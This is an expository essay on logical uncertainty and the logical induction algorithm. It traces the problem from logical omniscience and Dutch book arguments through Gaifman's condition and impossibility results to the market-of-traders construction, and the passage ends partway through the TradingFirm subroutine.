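# Logical induction and calibrated prediction of mathematical and computational facts

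## Why does probability theory leave no room for doubt about a computation?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. A person may understand every line of a program and still not know what it will print, because running it would take too long. Similarly, mathematicians know the axioms and the rules of proof but don't know whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from them. People still regard such claims as more or less likely, and research on logical uncertainty concerns what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should give them. The most developed answer so far is logical induction, a method that five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016.

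*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but cannot tell what will appear on the output wire. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the program may print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. Doubt about the coin is empirical and can be removed only by observation. Doubt about the digit is logical and could be removed by calculation alone. Most practical doubt mixes the two.

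Bayesian reasoning is the standard tool for handling empirical doubt. A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every claim and revises it by Bayes' theorem after each observation. This method fails for the digit of π, as a three-line argument shows. Suppose the digit is in fact 7.

1. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B is true in every possible case in which A is true.
2. 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, because there is no possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and this digit of π is anything else.
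3. So P(the digit is a 7) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

An ideal Bayesian is therefore as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit were a 4, the same argument would give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0. The laws of probability allow nothing in between, including the one in ten that most people would name. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, because anyone who obeys those laws exactly already knows every logical consequence of what they know. The argument fails for the coin at line 2, since there is a possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the coin landed tails.

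The law in line 1 has a serious defence, because Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti supported the laws of probability with a betting argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose the bettor money in every possible case. People are open to a Dutch book exactly when their probabilities break the laws. Suppose someone gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7, and so sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit and found a 7 buys the ticket and makes 90 cents. The digit is a 7 in every possible case, so this is a Dutch book. (A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin also wins, but the coin could have fallen the other way.) The argument therefore counts people as irrational for not having finished a long calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the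 observation that this standard is implausibly strict, since the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks.

### What a theory can prove, and how long it takes

A theory is a set of axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication and include the principle of mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. The last line of a proof is a theorem.

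A sentence is undecidable in PA if PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such sentences exist, provided that PA is consistent. For example, a program could go through all the proofs of PA one after another and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA has no proof that it does.

PA does prove the output of every program that stops. The run of such a program is a finite sequence of machine states. We can code each state as a number, so that each step to the next state is simple arithmetic that PA can verify. Writing out the whole run this way gives a proof of the program's output. PA therefore proves the value of each digit of π, since a program can calculate any one of them and then stop.

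However, a proof that follows a program's run step by step is at least as long as the run. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, a program that counts to 10^100 and then prints 0 will never finish on any real machine, but anyone who reads it can see what it would print. For many other programs, nobody knows a shortcut. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a short exposition for mathematicians, uses the example of the 10^100th digit of π. A proof of the answer exists, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the computing resources to find the digit in a reasonable time.

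Computer scientists roughly equate feasible work with work that takes polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on the nth case stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any such power. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can produce its nth item in time polynomial in n. For any program, the sentences "this program prints 0 on input n", for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., form an efficiently computable sequence, because they take little work to write down. Finding out whether the nth one is true may take 2ⁿ steps or far more, and logical uncertainty arises wherever claims are this much easier to state than to check.

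The laws of probability do not reflect that difference. Probabilities are coherent if they obey those laws over all the worlds consistent with a theory, where a world is a way of making every sentence true or false without contradicting the theory. Yuan reduces coherence to three conditions: a trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". The second condition introduces omniscience. Given the axioms of PA, every theorem of PA is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1, no matter how long its shortest proof is.

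A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that coherent probabilities for a theory amount to a probability distribution over its models, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Theorems are true in all the models. Only undecidable sentences are true in some and false in others, so only they can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA may therefore wonder whether PA is consistent, and may learn something on being told that it is, but cannot be uncertain about a digit of π, because calculation from the axioms would settle it.

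Adding worlds in which the digit has some other value doesn't solve the problem, because those worlds contain a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the calculation shows that the digit is odd, and a gambler imagines a world in which it is even. The digit is then both odd and even in that world, so it is provable there that a 1-dollar ticket pays a billion dollars. A gambler who gave that world a probability of one half and accepted its consequences would pay half a billion dollars for the ticket.

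Real reasoners learn theorems a few at a time rather than knowing them all from the start, and any account of logical uncertainty has to represent this. In logical induction, the predictor has a knowledge base, which is a finite list of established sentences that grows each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the source of these sentences a "deductive process". For example, the process could go through the proofs of PA in order of length and add each day's theorems to the list. If it never skips a proof, the list will eventually include the output of every program that halts, though this may take an extremely long time. The predictor's task is to assign a sensible probability to a claim before the answer appears on the list.

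A common test of "sensible" is calibration, which requires that about a fraction p of the claims a predictor gives probability p are true. Of 1,000 claims given 30%, for example, about 300 should be true. Mathematicians already make estimates that can be judged this way. Yuan notes that, by the prime number theorem, a reasonable probability that a very large number N is prime, before anyone has tested any divisors, is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For numbers near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230. But each of those numbers is either prime or not, so a coherent reasoner would have to give it a probability of 1 or 0.

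### Early repairs

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, considered the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. In his system this claim has probability 1 or 0. He thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to say about 1/10, but admitted that he had to reject that judgment under his own theory, as under most others. He therefore proposed weakening his axiom that equivalent claims have equal probabilities, so that it applied only to claims that "you" (his technical term for whoever holds the beliefs) have seen to be equivalent. A theorem then has probability 1 once you have proved it, but may have a different probability before that.

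Under the original axioms, a set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction is always unreasonable. With the change, Good remarked, it becomes correct to say that the set is *now* unreasonable, because it may have been reasonable until somebody found a proof, even if nothing was observed in the meantime. Good thought this mattered in practice. He pointed out that chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem simply because it seems very likely. For example, they will take the latest term of a convergent sequence to be close to the limit because the last three terms are close together.

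The statistician Leonard Savage was also troubled by the question of saving time. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. He was asking for a solution more than offering one, although Garrabrant and colleagues find in his paper several formal requirements that a solution should meet.

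The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's question in the same year. He stressed that the problem arises for any logical consequence, not just for facts about π. He proposed weakening the standard of coherence, and the Dutch book argument behind it, so that an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once the person has established it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach close in spirit to Hacking's, but they find his methods ultimately unsatisfactory and credit Eells with exposing flaws in them.

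Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) addresses the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. When general relativity accounted for the shift, physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But under Bayes' theorem, evidence that is already certain cannot support a theory, because if P(E) = 1, the probability of the theory given E is the same as its probability before. Garber proposed that the physicists had learned something else, that the theory implies E, and that they should update on that. This works only if they were less than certain of the implication beforehand, so it requires giving up logical omniscience.

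The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment on Yuan's exposition, gives a numerical example. Suppose you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, your formula gives the right area for a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but not that your formula gives it. If you had assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, then the probability of a pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, because a correct formula is certain to pass. Your confidence therefore rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, even though every fact involved is mathematical.

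Philosophers still disagree about whether Garber solved the problem of old evidence. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* finds serious internal difficulties in Garber's solution and its descendants, and maintains that a classical Bayesian can deal with old evidence without any such apparatus. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds the more recent versions, where the theory only makes the evidence likely, either unsound or under-motivated. For doubt about computations, the weak point is instead Corfield's 0.1. Bayes' theorem turns that number into 83% but provides no method for choosing it.

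Good's amended axiom has the same gap. Before anyone has calculated the millionth digit of π, the axiom allows a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7, but also a probability of 99%. If you have seen that exactly one of the ten possible digits must occur, your ten probabilities have to add up to 1, but the axiom doesn't constrain them further. Even if 7 has turned up about a tenth of the time in hundreds of thousands of digits, the axiom allows you to be 99% sure that the next digit is a 7, as long as that digit hasn't been calculated.

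With conjectures, such a moment may never come. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture is that this holds for a distance of 2. Garrabrant and colleagues report that they were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture after Zhang's result, and ask by how much they should have. Nobody has proved that Zhang's bound implies the conjecture, so a rule that constrains credences only through proven implications would let theirs rise by any amount, stay the same, or fall.

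## What should be required of a predictor of computations?

Because it is hard to say in advance what a satisfactory account of logical uncertainty would be, researchers have tended to list features that good reasoning seems to need, then work out which of them a single method can combine. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such features from the literature. Most are easiest to understand by looking at the bad predictors they rule out.

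A predictor is a program that takes a day n and a sentence φ and returns a probability, written Pₙ(φ). Its answer may change every day, because a reasoner can always learn more logical facts by thinking for longer. The most basic requirement is that a program can compute these probabilities. This rules out giving 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, which no program can do, even if it keeps correcting its guesses forever.

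A computable predictor can still be too slow to use. If it takes 2ⁿ steps on day n, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish the computation for day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list efficiency as a separate requirement. They cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued that any solution has to draw on complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need.

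### Respecting logic before the proof arrives

Coherent probabilities assign certainty to the result of every computation, so a predictor can't have them on any given day, but it can approach them over time. A predictor is coherent in the limit if Pₙ(φ) converges for every sentence φ and the limiting values are coherent. These values are the beliefs the predictor would reach with unlimited time to think.

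Coherence in the limit is too weak a requirement on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program called prg and the claims "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1". A predictor could give 100% to both claims until it has run prg on 7, and only then correct itself. It would be coherent in the limit, but until the correction it would pay 2 dollars for a pair of tickets that can pay out at most 1 dollar. We can tell without running prg that the claims exclude each other, so a good predictor's probabilities for them should add up to at most 1 from early on.

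Abram Demski, whose framework Garrabrant and colleagues build on, had required that by day n every theorem with a proof of length n or less gets probability 1. That doesn't help with prg, because the predictor can still hold any opinion it likes until it reaches the proof. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a stronger condition on the days before. A predictor is inductively coherent with respect to a theory if:

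1. Pₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever φ₁, φ₂, ... is an efficiently computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next.
3. Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are efficiently computable and, for each n, the theory proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

Suppose a fast program writes out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., and let ψₙ and χₙ be contradictions. Exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is then provably true for each n, so the condition on sums requires Pₙ(φₙ) to tend to 1. The predictor therefore learns these theorems in a timely manner, meaning that by day n it assigns the nth theorem a probability close to 1, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The shortest proof of φₙ may grow faster than exponentially with n, so the predictor has to assign φₙ a high probability long before it could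 prove it.

A similar argument covers equivalent claims. If φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent, then exactly one of φₙ, "not φₙ" and ⊥ is true, and the same holds for ψₙ, "not φₙ" and ⊥. The sum of the three probabilities in each set tends to 1, and subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Pₙ(ψₙ) tends to 0.

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the definition. It generates random programs, reads their outputs as lists of claims, and keeps the lists that are consistent with what it has accepted so far. The guarantee concerns the day on which the predictor learns a pattern, but computing a single probability on that day may take exponential time or worse.

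### Base rates, calibration and patterns

Inductive coherence does little to constrain the probabilities of claims that are related only statistically. For example, the ten claims that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 0, a 1, and so on up to 9 are easy to write down, but nobody knows how to find the digit without a huge calculation. An inductively coherent predictor's probabilities for these claims must approach a total of 1, but the definition doesn't require each one to get close to 10%.

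A separate requirement, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Savage, is that where nothing better is known, the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true. This rules out a predictor that is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. Deciding which claims are similar is hard. About 1 in 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime, but a good predictor should use a rate of about 1 in 115 for an odd number, because that is the rate among odd numbers of that size.

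In early 2016 it was unclear whether one method could both respect logical relations and match base rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a solution to each problem, but its *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the methods for one did not appear to help with the other and the two solutions looked quite difficult to reconcile.

Calibration is a related requirement. If 80% of the claims to which a predictor assigns a probability of 30% turn out to be true, its probabilities are misleading. But a predictor can be calibrated without being very useful. One that gives 10% to every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" is well calibrated if sevens make up a tenth of the digits, even if it ignores all the digits it has already calculated. So a predictor should also use any reliable pattern it could find.

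In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff studied how a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict a sequence of bits. His solution, called a universal semimeasure, gives some probability to every sequence that a program could produce, with more for simpler ones. It predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. No program can compute it, but we can require that a predictor of logical facts, given enough time, dominate it, meaning that the predictor's probability for any finite string of bits is never less than some fixed fraction of the universal one. If that fraction is 1/1024, the predictor's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, is at most 10 bits greater than the universal semimeasure's. This requirement rules out a predictor that still gives even odds on the next bit after a million days of bits alternating between 0 and 1.

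Garrabrant and colleagues also want something like Bayes' theorem to hold for a predictor's conditional probabilities. Otherwise the predictor could learn a new theorem without changing the probabilities it assigns to closely related conjectures. They also list the use of old evidence as a requirement, which is the problem Garber tried to solve.

### Staying open without losing money

A good reasoner should avoid extreme confidence in a mathematical claim that it has neither proved nor refuted. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the corresponding rule for ordinary probabilities Cromwell's law. A Bayesian who gives a claim probability 0 can never raise it, whatever the evidence. Predictors that revise their beliefs in other ways can recover from a 0, so Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the probability of an unsettled claim should not stay at 0 or 1 forever. They call this requirement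 non-dogmatism.

A stronger version, uniform non-dogmatism, applies to whole theories. It requires that for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the probability that the first n axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. PA, for example, has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies a separate axiom for each property that the language can express. If a predictor gives each axiom a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, its probability for the first thousand together is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and this falls towards zero as more axioms are added. The predictor therefore violates the requirement, because it is certain that PA as a whole is false.

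De Finetti's betting argument is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, so Garrabrant and colleagues require only that nobody can run a Dutch book against the predictor in practice. A predictor fails this requirement if a bookmaker can keep winning with a quick method, but not if the bookmaker wins by finding the millionth digit of π through a long calculation. The logical induction criterion is a precise form of this requirement, in which "quick" means computable in polynomial time.

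Two of the requirements concern a reasoner's beliefs about itself. Introspection means that if the reasoner knows something, it also knows that it knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure this is desirable, since a reasoner may have implicit knowledge, and it isn't clear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop. Self-trust means that the reasoner expects its future opinions on a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Gödel, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of self-trust, although mathematicians seem to have a fair amount of it.

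A predictor might also have to answer questions about things that cannot happen. A mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false will say that some elliptic curves would not be modular, even though in classical logic everything would follow. A deterministic decision-making program faces similar questions when it compares its options, because every option except the one it will choose is impossible.

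A predictor also has to choose what to think about. MIRI gives the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. The agent needs to think about this one comparison just enough to make a good choice. A predictor that works through every sentence of arithmetic in a fixed order might meet all the requirements on its beliefs and still be useless for this choice. This is Savage's cost of thinking again, and it partly concerns decisions as well as probabilities.

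### Why no program can be coherent

Some of these requirements conflict. The simplest conflict is between computability and full coherence on any single day. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent probability over PA for any sentence, to any accuracy. It could then calculate the probability to within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Since theorems have probability 1 and sentences that PA refutes have probability 0, the program would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, and it would always give an answer.

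No program S can do that. Let D be a program that runs S on the sentence "D prints 0" and prints 1 if S answers yes and 0 if S answers no. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) D always stops, so PA proves what it prints. If S answers yes, D prints 1, so PA refutes the sentence and the answer should have been no. If S answers no, D prints 0, so PA proves the sentence and the answer should have been yes. Logicians call the set of sentences PA proves and the set it refutes computably inseparable, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) cites Raymond Smullyan for this fact.

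The same paper points out that weaker theories don't have this problem. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication, and an algorithm can decide every sentence in it. Assigning probability 1 to its theorems and 0 to all other sentences is coherent and computable. The problem arises when a theory can describe arbitrary computations, which is also what makes it useful for predicting them.

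### Gaifman's condition

Coherence in the limit survives this argument, since a program can approach values that it can never calculate. But the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a further condition that does not fit so easily. It concerns generalizations of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". Gaifman's condition is that as the reasoner checks more instances, and the checked instances grow to cover all the numbers, its belief in the generalization should tend to 1. For coherent probabilities over arithmetic it reads:

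P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ... and ψ(n)).

Logicians call a generalization Π₁ if a program can check each instance. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, PA proves every instance, so each finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the conjecture must then have probability 1 too, whether or not it has a proof. The consistency of PA is also a Π₁ claim, because a program can check whether any given PA proof ends in 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, a coherent reasoner who meets Gaifman's condition is certain that it is, although PA cannot prove this.

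In July 2013 Will Sawin and Demski found that if a computable predictor becomes sure of true Π₁ claims and satisfies some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short true Π₂ claims, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). A Π₂ claim has the form "for every k there is an n such that ...", followed by something a program can check. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every k there is a prime p above k such that p + 2 is also prime. A comment under *Some MIRI workshop stuff* gives a sharper form of Sawin's theorem, in which some true Π₂ claim gets probability 0.

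A sentence about its own probability shows how this happens. Let Pₙ be the predictor's probabilities on day n, and assume they converge. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence φ that is equivalent to:

for every k ≥ 1 there is an n > k such that Pₙ(φ) < 1/k.

Suppose φ is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(φ) is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π₁ claim, so the probability the predictor assigns to it tends to 1. But the claim implies that φ is false, so the probability of φ must tend to 0, contradicting the lower bound of 1/k. Hence φ is true. Its probability therefore gets arbitrarily close to 0, and since the probabilities converge, their limit is 0.

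So the predictor ends up certain that φ is false, although φ is true. PA proves only true sentences, so it cannot refute φ, and non-dogmatism therefore rules out this certainty. The argument uses coherence only to conclude that when one claim provably rules out another, certainty about the first brings the probability of the second to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues report that computability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman's condition and a very weak form of coherence in the limit are incompatible. Full coherence in the limit conflicts with computability and Gaifman's condition even without non-dogmatism.

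### Putnam's two conditions

Philosophers faced a similar conflict in inductive logic, the project of assigning to each hypothesis the degree to which the evidence supports it. Hilary Putnam held that such a system should have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. He thought of an inductive logic as the design of a learning machine, so the logic would be useless if the machine could not access its own probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) takes a rich language to include at least arithmetic, and treats computability as the ideal form of access.

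They start from a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It adds empirical predicates, such as "the xth swan is white", to the language of arithmetic, and interprets arithmetic over the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Possible worlds differ only in their empirical facts, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.

Mercier and colleagues show that such probabilities are not even arithmetically definable. Arithmetical definability is a far weaker property than computability. A set or function has it if some formula of arithmetic specifies it, however many times the formula alternates between "for every" and "there is". A formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, because a sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when its probability is 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

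The trouble comes from the fixed domain. If 0, 1, 2, ... are the only objects, then "some x has property ψ" is true exactly when 0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it, and so on. Its probability must therefore be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has ψ, which is Gaifman's condition for "there is" claims. Mercier and colleagues consider the assumption natural, since most people take "all swans are white" to mean that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on.

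Dropping the fixed domain but keeping Gaifman's condition doesn't help. PA proves every true sentence that says some program stops, so those sentences get probability 1. A negation gets 1 minus the probability of the original sentence. Gaifman's condition then extends the correct probabilities to sentences with one more quantifier ("for every" or "there is"). By induction, every sentence of pure arithmetic gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

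Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth with provability. Their weaker axioms require only that theorems of PA (extended with the empirical predicates) get probability 1 and that, when PA refutes the conjunction of two claims, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Some arithmetically definable probabilities satisfy these axioms. One can be constructed by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless the theory, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case its negation is accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0.

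A program can approximate this by searching only for refutations of length n on day n and revising its answers when it finds one. It revises its answer for each sentence only finitely often, so each answer eventually stops changing. Mercier and colleagues then start the construction from different assumptions about the empirical predicates and average the results, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that respond to evidence.

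Those probabilities are still not computable, as the argument about D suggests. No program can even approach all of them from below by reporting daily lower bounds that converge to the true values. If one could, it would do so for both a claim and its negation. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the lower bounds for the negation would give upper bounds for the claim, and the claim's probability would be computable.

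### Which requirement to give up

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, keep Gaifman's condition because they want universal hypotheses to gain support from their instances. Much of the point of induction is to become confident of general laws, such as laws of nature. They also want to avoid dogmatism, but the two aims conflict in their strongest forms. The strong Cournot principle gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model. If PA is consistent, it has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true, yet Gaifman's condition gives that sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore construct probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition and a weaker form of the Cournot principle, but by Sawin and Demski's result, no program can even approximate these probabilities.

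Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula defines their probabilities, so they counted a probability function as definable if its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fifth swan is white and the sixth is not", are definable. Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, because the definable values no longer cover mathematical claims. This objection is decisive for predicting computations, since the claims to be predicted are all arithmetical.

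Others start from what a bounded agent can compute and adjust the remaining norms to fit, as Josiah Lopez-Wild does in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities need to add up over infinitely many exclusive events or only over finitely many. He proves that, on a broad class of spaces, every computable probability measure that adds up over finitely many events also adds up over infinitely many, and concludes that bounded agents should meet the stronger requirement.

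Mercier and colleagues would weaken the coherence requirement. They think convergence in the limit is not enough for finite beings, who cannot tell on any given day how far the current value is from the final one. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may be inconsistent, and requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B is certain of B. This is close to the proposals of Good and Hacking, and it leaves the same gap before anyone has learned the implication.

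Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's condition. A logical inductor working from PA may eventually confirm that any given number of possible proofs fail to reach a contradiction, but its probability that PA is consistent will still stay below 1 in the limit. This is a real loss for confirming general laws, including claims that a program will run forever when PA cannot prove them. It matters much less for predicting the output of a program that stops, because PA proves what such a program prints and the inductor's probability for the right answer tends to 1.

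Garrabrant and colleagues also give up efficiency and the ability to choose what to think about, and they consider it unclear whether their algorithm meets the requirements on counterpossible questions and old evidence. It meets the other twelve requirements, although they grant that how well is debatable, because it meets some only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about convergence therefore applies to it too. But Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the twelve, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

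## How is a logical inductor computed, and what does it cost?

Garrabrant and colleagues compute a logical inductor by simulating a market. They treat the probability Pₙ(φ) as the price on day n of a share in φ, which pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, their algorithm collects the orders that a growing number of betting strategies would place, then picks prices at which the strategies as a group can make almost no money. If a pattern in mathematics would let a strategy keep profiting, the prices must move until they reflect it.

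### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a betting strategy that places an order every day. The order is a formula that sets the number of shares based on the day's prices, which don't exist yet when the trader writes it. For example, the order might be "buy 0.9 − p shares of φ", where p is today's price of φ in dollars. At a price of 60 cents, this order buys 0.3 shares for 18 cents. At 95 cents, it sells 0.05 shares. A seller receives the price and owes 1 dollar per share if φ is true.

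An order can use prices from today and any earlier day. It can combine prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division in which the divisor is always at least 1. All these operations are continuous, so an order can't jump from buying to selling as the price changes.

The continuity restriction matters because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth a dollar; otherwise it is false and worth nothing. A trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price would make money whatever the price was. If a trader's order is continuous and it buys at 49 cents and sells at 50 cents, it must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can set that price. In an early draft, Garrabrant and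 colleagues describe the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which depends on which sentences are true. The algorithm therefore values the shares in every world that contains the sentences in the knowledge base so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world may still contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all these worlds and all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

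Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence is added to the knowledge base on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false in some possible worlds, and in those worlds the trader is down by as much as $4.50. From day 10, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. The trader exploits the market because its losses can never exceed $4.50 while its gains keep growing.

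A trader can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is added to the knowledge base, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

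### Listing every trader

The algorithm has to resist exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, so it needs a list of these traders. It can't build the list by testing which programs run in polynomial time, because no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard method to list all efficiently computable traders. They pair each program with each polynomial in n (for example, 5n² or n³ + 7). For each pair, the algorithm runs the program on input n for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program stops in time and prints a valid order, the trader places that order on day n. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every pair defines an efficiently computable trader, because the polynomial limits its running time. Every efficiently computable trader is also on the list, because some polynomial gives its program enough time.

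The kth trader starts trading on day k, so the algorithm handles only n traders on day n. A trader that could exploit the market from day 1 could also exploit it from day k, because it misses only a finite number of trades.

### Capping losses

The next step is to combine the traders into one, but simply adding up their orders would not work. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses two, the combined trader loses money. A market that only has to stop the combined trader from profiting could therefore let the first trader gain forever.

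A subroutine called Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a limit b on its losses. Suppose a trader's past trades have a net worth of H in some world, and today's order would lose L in that world. The trader then has b + H left to lose. Budgeter multiplies the order by

1 / max(1, L / (b + H)),

using whichever world consistent with the knowledge base gives the smallest result. If the order could lose three times what the trader has left, Budgeter cuts it to a third. If the trader can afford the order in every world, Budgeter leaves it unchanged. Once the trader's original orders would have lost b or more in some world that was consistent with the knowledge base at the time, it stops trading for good. L depends on today's prices, so the result is still a formula, and it is still continuous.

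The knowledge base affects the prices at this step. Once it includes φ, traders that sold φ have lost money in every remaining world and may have to reduce their orders, while traders that own φ have more to spend.

According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the algorithm enforced logic through special exchange rules. A trader who held one share in S and one in "not S" could exchange the pair for a dollar. If S cost 50 cents and "not S" cost 45 cents, buying both gave a guaranteed profit of 5 cents, and such trades pushed the two prices towards a total of 1 dollar. The published version lets traders bet on any combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". It needs no exchange rule, because the pair is already worth a dollar in every world that Budgeter considers.

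### Adding the traders together

A subroutine called TradingFirm combines the traders into a single order. The amount each trader needs to risk isn't known in advance, so TradingFirm includes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars, and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). The weights for trader 1 are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights for trader 2 add up to 1/4.

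A program can calculate this sum even though it is written with infinitely many terms. For each day, the program can compute a number C larger than any loss a trader could have had so far. All the copies with budgets above C place the same order, so the program can replace them with one copy that has their total weight.

The weights also ensure that TradingFirm never has a net loss of more than 2 dollars. The copy with budget b loses at most b dollars before weighting, and the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2.

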